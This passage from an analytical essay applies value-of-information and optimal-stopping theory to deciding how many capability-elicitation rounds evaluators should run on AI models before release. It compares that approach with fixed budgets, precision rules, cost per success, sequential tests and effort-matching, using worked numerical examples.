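A round is therefore worth its own net gain plus the value of the choices it makes possible. In *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) derive the same split for tuning machine-learning models and call the second part the option value.

The myopic rule leaves out the option value of running further rounds. Since that value can't be negative, a round that is worth its cost on its own is still worth running when later rounds are counted. The rule can therefore err only by stopping too early.

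### When one round ahead is enough

The myopic rule is right to stop at p if it would also stop at every posterior that further rounds could lead to. The total fall in expected loss from any plan of further rounds is the sum of the falls from each round, so the plan's net gain is the sum of its rounds' net gains, each weighted by the chance of reaching that round. If the condition holds, no round is worth more than it costs, so the plan's net gain can't be positive and no plan beats stopping.

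Ferguson (2008), in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, proves the result by working backwards. With one round left, looking one round ahead covers everything that remains, so the evaluator stops. With two left, the last round isn't worth running, so the problem again reduces to a single round, and the same argument extends to any finite number of rounds. It doesn't cover plans of unlimited length. In one of Ferguson's counterexamples, the reward is 1/(n + 1) for stopping after n steps and 2 for never stopping, so each further step lowers the reward for stopping, even though never stopping is best. This can't happen in elicitation, because each round costs c and all the rounds together can't save more than the EVPI. No worthwhile plan therefore averages more than EVPI/c rounds, which is 20 in the running example.

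The running example meets the condition. The myopic rule stops after six null results, and it would also stop after a seventh round, whatever the result. If the seventh round were null, p would fall further and the next round would be worth even less. If it found the hazard, p would be 100%, the developer would restrict the model, and there would be nothing left to learn. Six rounds is therefore the best possible limit. The plan is worth $11.7 million net, slightly more than a fixed batch of six, because testing ends early if a round finds the hazard.

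The condition can fail once there are false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the myopic rule stops after four null results, when p is 0.53% and the next round alone is worth $0.59 million. But that round has a 2.1% chance of a positive result, which would raise p to 7.4% and make restriction the default. The evaluator could then run up to eight more rounds, and the developer would release the model only if all of them were null. This follow-up has an expected net gain of about $28 million, so the chance to use it adds about $0.60 million to the value of the fifth round. The total of $1.19 million exceeds the cost, so stopping after four rounds is premature. This assumes that later rounds would not repeat the false alarm, as they might if a grading flaw caused it.

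### Models that start out restricted

A much larger failure occurs when restriction is the default. Suppose p is 20% and everything else, including the false-alarm rate of zero, is as in the running example. Successive null results lower p to 14.9%, 10.9%, 7.9%, 5.7% and 4.0%. Only the fifth takes p below the break-even probability of 4.8%, so a programme of one to four rounds has an EVSI of zero.

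Longer plans are valuable. Suppose the evaluator runs up to n rounds and stops at any discovery, and the developer releases the model if all n are null. For n of five or more, the expected loss falls by

(1 − p)D − p × 0.7ⁿ × L = $40 million − $200 million × 0.7ⁿ

A harmless model goes through all n rounds, while a hazardous one takes about three on average before a round finds the hazard. The table subtracts the expected cost:

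| Maximum rounds | Fall in expected loss | Expected cost of testing | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0 | $1.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| 4 | $0 | $3.7 million | −$3.7 million |
| 5 | $6.4 million | $4.6 million | $1.8 million |
| 6 | $16.5 million | $5.4 million | $11.1 million |
| 8 | $28.5 million | $7.0 million | $21.4 million |
| 10 | $34.4 million | $8.6 million | $25.7 million |
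| 13 | $38.1 million | $11.1 million | $27.0 million |
| 15 | $39.1 million | $12.7 million | $26.4 million |

The best plan allows up to 13 rounds and is worth about $27 million net, but an evaluator who looked only one round ahead would never start it. The plan has an 80% chance of ending in release, and a 0.19% chance that the developer releases a hazardous model.

This failure affects the models that evaluators worry about most. In the example, a single round is worth its cost only when p is between 0.33% and 6.5%. Above that range, an evaluator following the myopic rule would do no testing, and the developer would restrict the model. This keeps dangerous models off the market, but it also holds back the four models in five that are harmless, at a cost of $50 million each.

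The $27 million depends on the rounds being independent. If the hit rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05, as in the earlier example of an uncertain method, 13 rounds would miss a hazard 26% of the time instead of 1%. It would take 18 null results to bring p below break-even, and no plan of repeated rounds would cover its cost. A long programme for clearing a suspect model therefore needs rounds different enough that one can find what another missed.

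### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the general problem in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that when there are only a few acts to choose from, each is best over a range of beliefs. If the prior lies inside one of those ranges, information that barely moves the prior doesn't change which act is best, so it is worth nothing.

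*Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that if the first small amount of information is worth nothing but a larger amount is worth something, the value must grow at an increasing rate somewhere. In the 20% example, the fifth round in a plan lowers the expected loss by $6.4 million and the sixth lowers it by another $10.1 million. The returns diminish only from the seventh round on.

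Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and possible results, which fits the two-state, two-result rounds used here. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) gives conditions that also cover more general problems. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the information, not on the decision-maker's preferences.

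Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Suppose the measure is the average distance between the prior and the posterior, and the decision-maker can choose the most useful test of each size. Then the first small amount of information always has some value, provided that more than one act is worth considering. This is possible because a small test can occasionally move beliefs a long way instead of moving them slightly every time.

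A check that proves a harmless model harmless 5% of the time, and otherwise reveals almost nothing, would be worth 0.8 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $2 million, at p = 20%. An ordinary round is worth zero at that p. An evaluator facing a restricted model should look for such checks, but they will be hard to find because a null result never proves a model harmless.

### Two thresholds for p

When the same round can be repeated indefinitely, the non-myopic rule has a simple form. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) studies a decision-maker who can either stop and act or continue sampling at a cost, and gives explicit solutions for two acts and a constant cost per observation. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026), a review of how companies compare versions of a product, sets out the argument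 for two hypotheses.

For any fixed plan, the expected loss is a straight line in p, since it is a weighted average of the plan's loss with the hazard and its loss without. V(p) is the lowest of these lines at each p, so its graph can only bend downwards. The expected losses from releasing at once and from restricting at once are also straight lines. So if release is the best option at some p, it is also best at every lower p, and if restriction is best at some p, it is also best at every higher p. The evaluator should test in the single interval between these two ranges.

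In the running example, the interval extends from 0.33% to about 88%. The lower threshold is c/(dL), the same as under the myopic rule, because the condition for myopic stopping holds there. The upper threshold is far above the myopic rule's 6.5%. Even when p is just below 88%, a plan of up to 22 rounds is worth its cost because the model might be harmless, and if it isn't, the plan will probably end within a few rounds. The upper threshold also assumes independent rounds.

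The thresholds also show when to stop trying to clear a suspect model. For an evaluator who starts at p = 20%, further rounds are worth running until p falls below 0.33%, which takes 13 null results. Stopping as soon as p drops below the break-even probability of 4.8% would be too early.

### Rounds that prepare for other rounds

Some work provides no evidence about the hazard itself but makes later rounds more likely to find it. A team might build a scaffold, collect demonstrations for fine-tuning or set up an isolated network for the model to attack. Suppose the evaluator's current methods have no chance of finding the hazard, but a $1 million setup round would raise the next round's hit rate from 0 to 0.6. The setup alone can't change the decision, so its EVSI is zero and an evaluator following the myopic rule would skip it.

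At p = 2%, the round after the setup would be worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $1 billion, or $12 million. Each of the two rounds costs $1 million, so the evaluator's expected net gain is $10 million. In the Bellman equation, the setup has an immediate net gain of −$1 million and an option value of $11 million.

The setup needs only a 1 in 11 chance of success to break even if the evaluator can see whether it has worked before paying for the next round. It is worth more if the evaluator can reuse it. With up to three rounds after the setup, the net gain is $14.7 million, compared with $11.7 million from the running example's six rounds at a hit rate of 0.3. Yet an evaluator who could choose either would start with the ordinary round under the myopic rule, because that round has a gain of $5 million by itself and the setup has a loss.

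Vu and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A search can advance one candidate, with a penalty of 1/8 per step. The first step always scores 0, and the second scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. A search that looks only one step ahead stops immediately, although taking both steps has an expected gain of 1/4 after penalties.

In their other example, the best score so far is 1/2, each step costs 1/5, and only two steps remain. One of three candidates would score 1, but nobody knows which. Trying any one of them has an expected gain of 1/6, which is less than it costs. A diagnostic step can't beat the best score, but it identifies the right candidate, and trying that candidate then gains 1/2 for certain. Together, the two steps gain 1/10 after costs. For the same reason, a pilot that shows which elicitation method suits a model could be worth running even if it had no chance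 of finding the hazard.

### How much myopic stopping loses

Vu and colleagues also measured the loss in searches for good machine-learning configurations. Such a search trains many candidates in increments, pausing and resuming them. The payoff is the best score found minus a fixed amount for each increment of training. Under the one-step rule, the search trains the candidate with the largest expected improvement and stops when no expected improvement exceeds that amount.

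Their two-step correction applies only when the one-step rule would stop. A program picks a promising candidate and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the value of running one more increment and then, if the result justifies it, a second. If the bound is positive, the search runs the first increment and reassesses. Otherwise it stops. This correction can't lower the expected payoff as long as the statistical model used to forecast scores is right.

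The researchers used 59 tasks from three benchmarks and seven costs, from 0.0001 to 0.01 per increment on a score scale of 0 to 1. Each search had 32 candidates, with 50 repeats for each task and cost. To compare the one-step rule with the optimum, they took 840 searches at the point where the rule stopped and reduced them to three candidates with two increments each, small enough to solve exactly. Stopping was optimal in 72.5% of these cases and lost less than the cost of one increment in 89.8%. An ideal two-step correction recovered 99.2% of the total loss.

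The losses were concentrated at low costs. Stops were optimal in 84% of the reduced cases at the two highest costs and in 68% at the other five. For the full set of 32 candidates, the researchers could only calculate bounds. These showed that one-step stops were premature on average at every cost up to 0.001. At high costs, the bounds were too loose to confirm that stops were close to optimal.

Results on recorded training runs were more mixed. Across 21 combinations of benchmark and cost, the correction gave a significant gain in two, both at low costs, and a significant loss in three, all on the same benchmark. In seven of the nine combinations with a cost of 0.002 or more, the test ruled out an average gain from the correction as large as the cost of one increment. The guarantee holds only under the forecasting model, which real learning curves didn't always follow. An evaluator who plans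 13 rounds ahead similarly relies on the estimated hit rate for all 13.

A higher cost per round lowers the option value, because it makes every later round less attractive, and increases the shortfall that the option value has to cover. With p at 20%, the myopic rule forgoes $27.0 million when a round costs $1 million, $17.1 million at $2 million and $8.4 million at $3 million. Above about $4.1 million per round, no plan is worth running, so stopping at once is right.

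This suggests that when the cost of a round is small relative to the stakes, as it often is in elicitation, the evaluator should treat a myopic decision to stop as provisional. The study can't show how small the cost must be, because it measures costs in points of test score and its searches look for the best of many candidates. A low cost also doesn't make every stop premature. At p = 2% in the running example, the myopic rule stops at exactly the right time.

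### Checking a decision to stop

Since a myopic decision to continue is always right, the evaluator needs to look further ahead only when the myopic rule would stop. Three methods are practical.

**Valuing whole batches** takes the least effort. The evaluator calculates the net gain from two rounds, three rounds and so on, as if committed to running them all. If any batch has a positive net gain, the evaluator runs one round and repeats the calculation. Ferguson shows that this rule is at least as good as the myopic one. With p at 20%, the best batch has 12 rounds and a net gain of $25.2 million, so the evaluator needs only one spreadsheet column to see that testing should start.

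Heckerman and colleagues extend the idea to tests of different kinds. If no single test is worth its cost, they rank the tests by net value and then estimate the value of running the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the decision-maker runs the top test and starts again.

A group of m yes-or-no tests has 2ᵐ possible combinations of results, too many to list when m is large. Heckerman and colleagues avoid listing them by using the logarithm of the odds, which each result changes by a fixed amount. With a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a null result lowers the log odds by 0.34 and a positive one raises them by 2.71. Clearing a model that starts at 20% requires a drop of 1.61, so five null results are enough, but a single positive would cancel about eight of them. With many independent tests, the total change approximately follows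 a normal distribution, so the evaluator can look up the chance that it passes the threshold.

Their method needs two states and two acts, and it allows only some kinds of dependence between tests. They didn't measure how much the method improves on myopic analysis. They cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which a myopic analysis did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, so the simpler approach can work well.

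*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) compares methods for choosing the best of several items after noisy measurements that use up resources. In its "semi-myopic" methods, a program values every batch of measurements that meets some constraint, picks the best batch, makes one measurement from it and recalculates. Making all the measurements in the batch without recalculating performed poorly.

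The version they recommend, called "blinkered", considers only repeated measurements of a single item. With two items and up to five measurements, it improved the final result by an average of 0.15 over the myopic method, where the largest possible difference was 0.5. Searching every possible batch did only marginally better and took exponentially more work. But when the items' values were strongly related, batches with at most one measurement of each item did better.

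A blinkered search would find the long plan for the 20% model, because that plan repeats one kind of round. It would miss the setup round, because repeating the setup reveals nothing. To find it, the evaluator has to include in the search a batch that combines the setup with the round that uses it.

**Looking two steps ahead** means asking, for each result the next round might give, whether one more round would then be worth running:

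two-step value = (EVSI − c) + E[max(0, EVSI′ − c)]

Here EVSI′ is the value of the best round available after the result. For the setup round, this correctly gives −$1 million + $11 million. The method also includes the value of using a diagnostic pilot's result to choose the second round, which a fixed batch would miss. But it fails for the 20% model, where two rounds are worth no more than one.

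Ferguson describes a compromise in which the evaluator plans two review points, each any number of rounds ahead. The evaluator runs rounds up to the first point, looks at the results, and then either stops or continues to the second. In an example that estimates an average from counts, the myopic rule, the best fixed batch and the two-step method would all stop immediately, even though it is worth taking one observation and then, if the result justifies it, 40 more.

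**Solving backwards on a grid of p** takes the most work and gives the full answer:

1. List values of p from near 0 to near 1, evenly spaced in the logarithm of the odds.
2. For no rounds remaining, enter the smaller of pL and (1 − p)D beside each value.
3. For one round remaining, enter the smallest of pL, (1 − p)D and the cost of a round plus the average of the previous column's entries at the posteriors the round could lead to.
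4. Add columns for two rounds, three rounds and so on, until the entries stop changing.
5. Mark the values of p at which running a round gives the smallest entry. Those are where the evaluator should test.

For the 20% model, the entry stays at $40 million with up to four rounds remaining. It drops to $38.2 million with five, $28.9 million with six and $13.0 million with 13, and then stops changing. In the running example, a null result always lowers the logarithm of the odds by 0.357, so a grid spaced at a tenth of that includes every posterior. About 400 rows and 22 columns cover probabilities from 0.01% to 99%.

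The grid stays small because p summarises everything the evaluator has learned. Ferguson notes that without such a summary, a problem with ten possible results per stage and 20 stages is already too large to solve. If the hit rate is uncertain, the evaluator has to track both p and the probability that the method is weak. With no false alarms, the number of null results so far determines both, so the evaluator can replace the grid of p with one row for each number of null results. A setup round needs two grids, one for before the setup and one for after, and moving from the first to the second incurs the setup cost.

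## How the rule compares with those now in use

Evaluators already have ways of deciding when to stop, and most are simpler than calculating EVSI. The table lists six of them and the EVSI inputs that each leaves out.

| Rule | The evaluator stops when | Inputs left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed budget | the planned attempts, tokens or money run out | p, d, L, D |
| Precision | the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped getting more precise | p, L, D, c |
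| Lowest cost per success | each attempt reaches the length at which successes are cheapest | p, L, D |
| Test for absence | the results would be unlikely if the capability were present | p, L, D, c |
| Evidence threshold | a null result is strong enough to justify release | c |
| Matched effort | the evaluator has tried as hard as likely misusers would | p, D, c |

None of these rules needs a dollar figure for L, and only the evidence threshold needs p. This is an advantage because experts can disagree about either value by a factor of ten.

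### Fixed budgets

Most evaluators fix the number of tasks and repeats in advance and cap the budget for each attempt. AISI explains that caps keep tests affordable and let evaluators compare models on equal terms. Evaluators who use caps also assume that a larger budget would hardly change the score, which is no longer true for recent models on hacking tasks.

A second weakness, described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, is that a sample size chosen before the run can't be adjusted as results come in. An evaluator may keep measuring scores that are already clear and run out of money before the harder cases are clear. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, add that no single sample size suits every purpose. A developer looking for bugs needs only a rough score, while someone choosing between two closely matched models needs a lot of data.

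A fixed budget also does not vary with the stakes. Six rounds is the best limit for the running example, where p is 2%. If p were 0.2%, even the first round would not be worth running, and if p were 20%, the best limit would be 13. An organisation that gives every model six rounds will test a model with a p of 0.2% too much and one with a p of 20% too little.

The best argument for a fixed budget is that outsiders can check it. A developer that announces its budget in advance can't stop testing when convenient or adjust its estimate of L to justify stopping. A cap can also be realistic. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, point out that tests of security agents usually measure peak ability under generous budgets, while in real operations every reasoning step and tool call costs money.

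An evaluator can also adapt the plan within a fixed total. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a design in which each run ends at its first decisive event, such as a success, and the evaluator uses earlier results to choose which runs to extend. The total can never exceed the budget. Someone still has to choose that budget, and EVSI is one way to do it. In the running example, any batch of four to seven rounds came within 5% of the best net gain, so one budget calculated for a typical model should work well for others with similar stakes and a similar p.

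### Precision

Toby Pilditch of AISI describes a precision rule in *Knowing When to Stop*. His software, optstop, tracks a credible interval, which is a range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). If the interval runs from θ₁ to θ₂, testing stops when

θ₂ − θ₁ < δ

where the evaluator chooses δ. With δ at 0.05, the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. The software applies this criterion to the repeats of each task and to each group of tasks, so one task can stop while others continue.

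Some intervals would take impractically many attempts to become that narrow, so optstop also has a stabilisation criterion. It fits a line through the most recent interval widths and stops when the slope is close to zero, unless the widths have begun to shrink faster again. If an evaluation meets neither criterion, it runs to its full planned length.

Pilditch tested the software in nine settings, which combined three types of score (pass or fail, ratings on a scale, and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. In each setting, the software ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The saving was smaller for pass-or-fail tasks (59% to 84%) than for continuous scores because a pass or a fail carries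 less information.

A precision rule is especially likely to stop too early when successes are rare, because a string of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately on synthetic data. With an actual success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

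The safeguard in effect lowers the required width from five percentage points to one. In a simpler model with a flat prior, an evaluator who saw only failures would need 68 attempts to reach a width of five points and 348 to reach one point. But the evaluator would need the same 348 attempts whether the hazard could cost $1 million or $1 billion.

A precise estimate can also leave the decision open. Suppose a developer would restrict any model that succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. After 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from about 8% to 12%, which is narrow enough to stop at a δ of 0.05, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model's true success rate reaches 10%. After 8 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is far too wide to stop, but the developer can already decide because the whole interval, from about 41% to 98%, is above 10%.

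Arviv and colleagues include a "threshold crossing" rule that handles both cases better. The evaluator stops once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and so would continue in the first case and stop in the second. But if the true rate were almost exactly 10%, testing could go on for a very long time. An evaluator using the EVSI rule might stop quite soon if harm rises smoothly with the success rate, because a model just above the threshold would then do little more damage than one just below it.

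Another of their rules stops testing when extra data adds little precision. On records from 206 models that handle both images and text, it cut the cost by 44% and lost only 0.13 points of precision. Stopping once the interval narrowed to 2.5 points either way cut the cost by 80%. Neither figure shows whether the lost precision would have mattered to a decision.

Precision and EVSI lead to much the same stopping point when the decision is simply what score to publish. Suppose an error in the score costs k times its square, the variance of the estimate after n attempts is v/n, and each attempt costs t. The expected total is

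kv/n + tn

which is lowest at n = √(kv/t). All the value of testing then comes from precision, so for a given v, the best plan is to stop at a particular interval width.

The best defence of precision rules is that an institute publishing scores for many readers can't know what each of them stands to lose, but all of them can use a precise score. AISI presents optstop as one method it has been exploring, and suggests trying it on finished evaluations before using it to stop live ones.

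### Lowest cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate, which doesn't show how little a success might cost. The expected cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. One leading model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224. Many attackers could afford that, even though the success rate looks reassuring.

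AISI suggests using this measure to choose a token budget for each attempt, by looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. When the budget is tiny, the cost per success is very high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget becomes large enough for the model to finish some tasks. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

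In symbols, let F(b) be the chance that an attempt succeeds within b tokens, and m(b) its average cost. The evaluator chooses b to minimise

m(b) / F(b)

Near the minimum, longer attempts are worthwhile as long as each extra success costs less than the current average.

The formula can leave out L because the best attempt length doesn't depend on it. The expected number of successes in a round is the money spent on attempts divided by the cost per success. When successes are rare, that number is close to the hit rate d. For a given budget, the attempt length with the lowest cost per success therefore gives the highest d, and so the highest pdL.

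The number of attempts worth making depends on L. If L in the running example were $100 million instead of $1 billion, the first round would be worth only $0.6 million and the evaluator wouldn't run it. The best length for an attempt would be the same. An evaluator can therefore use cost per success to design a round and EVSI to decide whether to run it.

The method fails when the hazard is harder than the tasks used to draw the curve. AISI's illustration has success rates of 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every failed attempt uses its full budget, failures use an average of 38 million tokens per success at the small budget and 117 million at the large one. The small budget therefore appears to need about a third as many tokens, but its attempts could be too short to show a harder hazard.

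If every attempt fails, there is no curve, because there are no successes. Irregular recommends reporting how much testers spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2. The evaluator can also calculate a minimum cost per success. If 1,000 independent attempts at $10 each all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%, so a success would cost at least about $3,300 on average.

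The main strength of cost per success is that evaluators can compare it with what attackers can afford, which is easier to research than the total harm they might do. The measure is suited to assessing attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is less useful for assessing a state-backed group attacking one well-defended system, because a failed attempt could expose the operation. Irregular also argues that spending on evaluation should be proportional to the potential damage. That would make the decision depend on L, which the formula for cost per success does not include.

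### Tests for absence

Evaluators can also test a null result formally. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from a success rate that would be dangerous and work out when an evaluator can conclude that the true rate is lower. They find that several widely cited evaluations reported a capability absent after too few trials to support the claim.

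The simplest version requires every attempt to fail. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the chance that n independent attempts all fail as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the true success rate. To rule out a 10% success rate with a 5% risk of error, the evaluator needs 29 failures in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

The number is 29 whether an attempt costs $10 or $1 million, so it can be far from the best number. In the earlier example with a beta prior and a 10% threshold, 50 attempts were worth $13.1 million and 100 were worth $15.6 million. At $10 per attempt, the second 50 would add $2.5 million of value for $500, so stopping at 29 would be much too early. At $1 million per attempt, even a batch of 20 would cost $20 million, and it was worth only $9.3 million.

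Sequential testing reduces the number of attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each attempt, the evaluator updates a running total of how much better the results fit a safe success rate than a dangerous one. Testing stops when the total passes an upper limit, which indicates a safe rate, or a lower limit, which indicates a dangerous one.

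Suppose the dangerous rate is 10%, the safe rate is 1% and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error. Each failure adds ln(0.99/0.9), or 0.095, to a running total, and each success subtracts ln(0.1/0.01), or 2.30. The test stops when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, in favor of the safe rate, or −2.94 in favor of the dangerous one. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 31 attempts, and one that succeeds 1% of the time takes about 40 on average. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error rates would need 61. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent.

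Under both Wald's test and the non-myopic EVSI rule, an evaluator continues between two limits and stops outside them, so the right limits would make the two procedures identical. The limits in Wald's test depend on chosen error rates, while those in the non-myopic rule depend on p, L, D and c.

With the running example's rounds and both error rates at 5%, an evaluator using Wald's test would clear a model after nine null results. The non-myopic rule requires six when p is 2% and 13 when p is 20%. Nine is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator has no idea which value of p is right.

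Some evaluators try to account for the stakes by choosing stricter error rates. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI helps people do harm, argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It recommends at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, with a 5% false-alarm rate. At the 95% minimum, the chance of missing that effect is also 5%, so the two error rates are equal even though the errors aren't equally harmful.

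The right balance between missed hazards and false alarms also depends on how likely the hazard is. In the running example, L is 20 times D, but at a p of 2%, false alarms still matter more because 98% of such models are harmless. Each percentage point of false alarms adds $0.49 million to the expected loss, compared with $0.2 million for each percentage point of missed hazards. At a p of 20%, missed hazards matter more, adding $2 million per percentage point compared with $0.4 million for false alarms.

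Regulators are familiar with error rates, and evaluators can fix them before testing begins. The glossary to the EU Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) lists adequate sample sizes and measures of statistical significance and power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. An evaluator who uses EVSI to decide when to stop will probably still need a test with fixed error rates to claim publicly that a capability is absent.

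### How much evidence a null result must carry

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes closest to the EVSI rule by linking the evidence required to the cost of each mistake. Write R for the loss ratio, which is L/D, and O for the prior odds of the hazard, p/(1 − p). To justify release, a null result must multiply the odds by a factor no larger than

τ = 1 / (R × O)

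This brings the odds down to D/L, which is the break-even probability expressed as odds.

Kaur converts τ into a number of trials by comparing two models. One produces harmful output at an elevated rate and the other at half that rate. Suppose releasing the dangerous model would be 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and both models are equally likely at the start. τ is then 0.01, and the evaluator needs this many trials without a single harmful output:

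| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the acceptable model never produced harmful output, the first row would require only 459 trials. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts. With 25 prompts in each group and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, Kaur's approximate correction multiplies the requirement by 3.4, raising 915 trials to about 3,100. When an expert adapts each prompt to the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial.

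Better elicitation can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 0.1%. Kaur also notes that developers almost never publish how often their methods succeed on a model known to have the capability, and nobody can weigh a null result without that rate.

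τ shows when release becomes the better act, but testing can be valuable after that point. In the running example, R is 20 and the prior odds are 1 to 49, so τ is 2.45. A value above 1 means that the developer would release the model without any further evidence. An evaluator who treated τ as a stopping point would run no rounds at all, yet six rounds have a net gain of $11.7 million because they might find the hazard.

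When p starts at 20%, τ is 0.2. Five null results reach it, but stopping there is again too early. The table compares the rules that set a maximum number of rounds. Under each rule, testing also ends if a round finds the hazard. The figures in brackets are net gains.

| Rule | p = 0.2% | p = 2% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-myopic EVSI | 0 ($0) | 6 ($11.7 million) | 13 ($27.0 million) |
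| Fixed budget of six rounds | 6 (−$4.2 million) | 6 ($11.7 million) | 6 ($11.1 million) |
| Wald's test, 5% error rates | 9 (−$7.1 million) | 9 ($10.3 million) | 9 ($24.1 million) |
| Stopping at Kaur's threshold | 0 ($0) | 0 ($0) | 5 ($1.8 million) |

The comparison is a little unfair to Kaur, who offers the sample sizes as minimums, not stopping points. It also favours EVSI, because it assumes that the evaluator knows p, L, D and d exactly.

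Kaur limits the number of trials to a feasible maximum, such as 100,000, but the formula for τ does not include the price of a trial. If each round cost $5 million, no programme of testing would be worthwhile for the model with a p of 20%, but τ would still be 0.2.

For very rare harms, the two approaches agree. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark further. An evaluator calculating EVSI would reach the same conclusion, because a larger benchmark could hardly change the decision.

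Kaur's threshold has two practical advantages. An organisation may be able to agree that a bad release is 100 times worse than a delay even if it can't put a price on either. Before testing, the evaluator can also work out which claims a null result would support.

### Matching the effort of misusers

The EU Code takes another approach, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, summarises in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires companies that sign to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the way the model is likely to be used. They can do this by adjusting the computing power, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

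Developers' own commitments tend to be less specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full capability elicitation among the elements their frameworks share, meaning that developers intend to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate what the models can do. Matching the effort of misusers also gives the evaluator a stopping point, if somebody specifies who the misusers are.

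Only one description in the Code's glossary is specific enough to use. It defines a class of non-state attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An evaluator could give a test team similar resources and stop testing when those resources ran out.

This approach ends the search at the same point as EVSI. L counts only harm that somebody could cause, so a capability that no user could elicit adds nothing to it. Elicitation rounds that go beyond any plausible user's effort therefore have no value.

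Within that limit, the two can differ widely. A months-long simulated attack would waste money on a model that fails the easiest hacking tasks. Matching one attacker's effort may also be far too little when there are many attackers. Suppose a single attacker's effort has a 30% chance of bringing out the capability if it is present. An evaluator who matches that effort has a hit rate of 0.3, but if ten attackers work independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. Attackers might also have better tools than the evaluator, which is why Irregular recommends a safety margin when estimating what an attack would cost.

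The best defence of effort-matching is that it depends on facts about the outside world. Security specialists can describe the budgets and skills of real attackers, and a developer can't reduce the amount of testing by choosing a convenient value for L. An evaluator calculating EVSI can include the same description in the written statement of the hazard.

### How close current practice comes

No developer or testing institute appears to have published an EVSI calculation for capability elicitation, though some may do similar calculations privately. Published guidance leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. AISI's elicitation checklist, for example, covers fixing obvious failures, giving the model suitable tools and exhausting the prompting techniques that could improve its performance. An evaluator can work through such a list without asking whether the last item was worth the resources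 it used.

The EU Code includes some of the same ideas as EVSI, but states them qualitatively. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so the stakes should affect how much testing a company does. Signatories also agree to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, and to broaden or deepen their assessment depending on what those evaluations, monitoring and serious incidents reveal. The Code leaves them to decide how much more testing a given risk or result justifies.

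Developers' frameworks rarely contain the figures this calculation needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on whether they defined the likelihood and severity of harm the company would accept. All twelve scored below 25%, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Even one number would help, because a company that said it would release a model with up to a 1% chance of a specified hazard would imply that it considers releasing a hazardous model 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one.

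Research on how to allocate testing effort is another starting point. Bova and colleagues model how well dangerous-capability tests track the abilities of new systems, and how uncertain progress and competition between developers can undermine those tests. Competition can prevent anyone from building good enough tests or from acting on the results, and either would lower EVSI.

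## Checking the answer before acting on it

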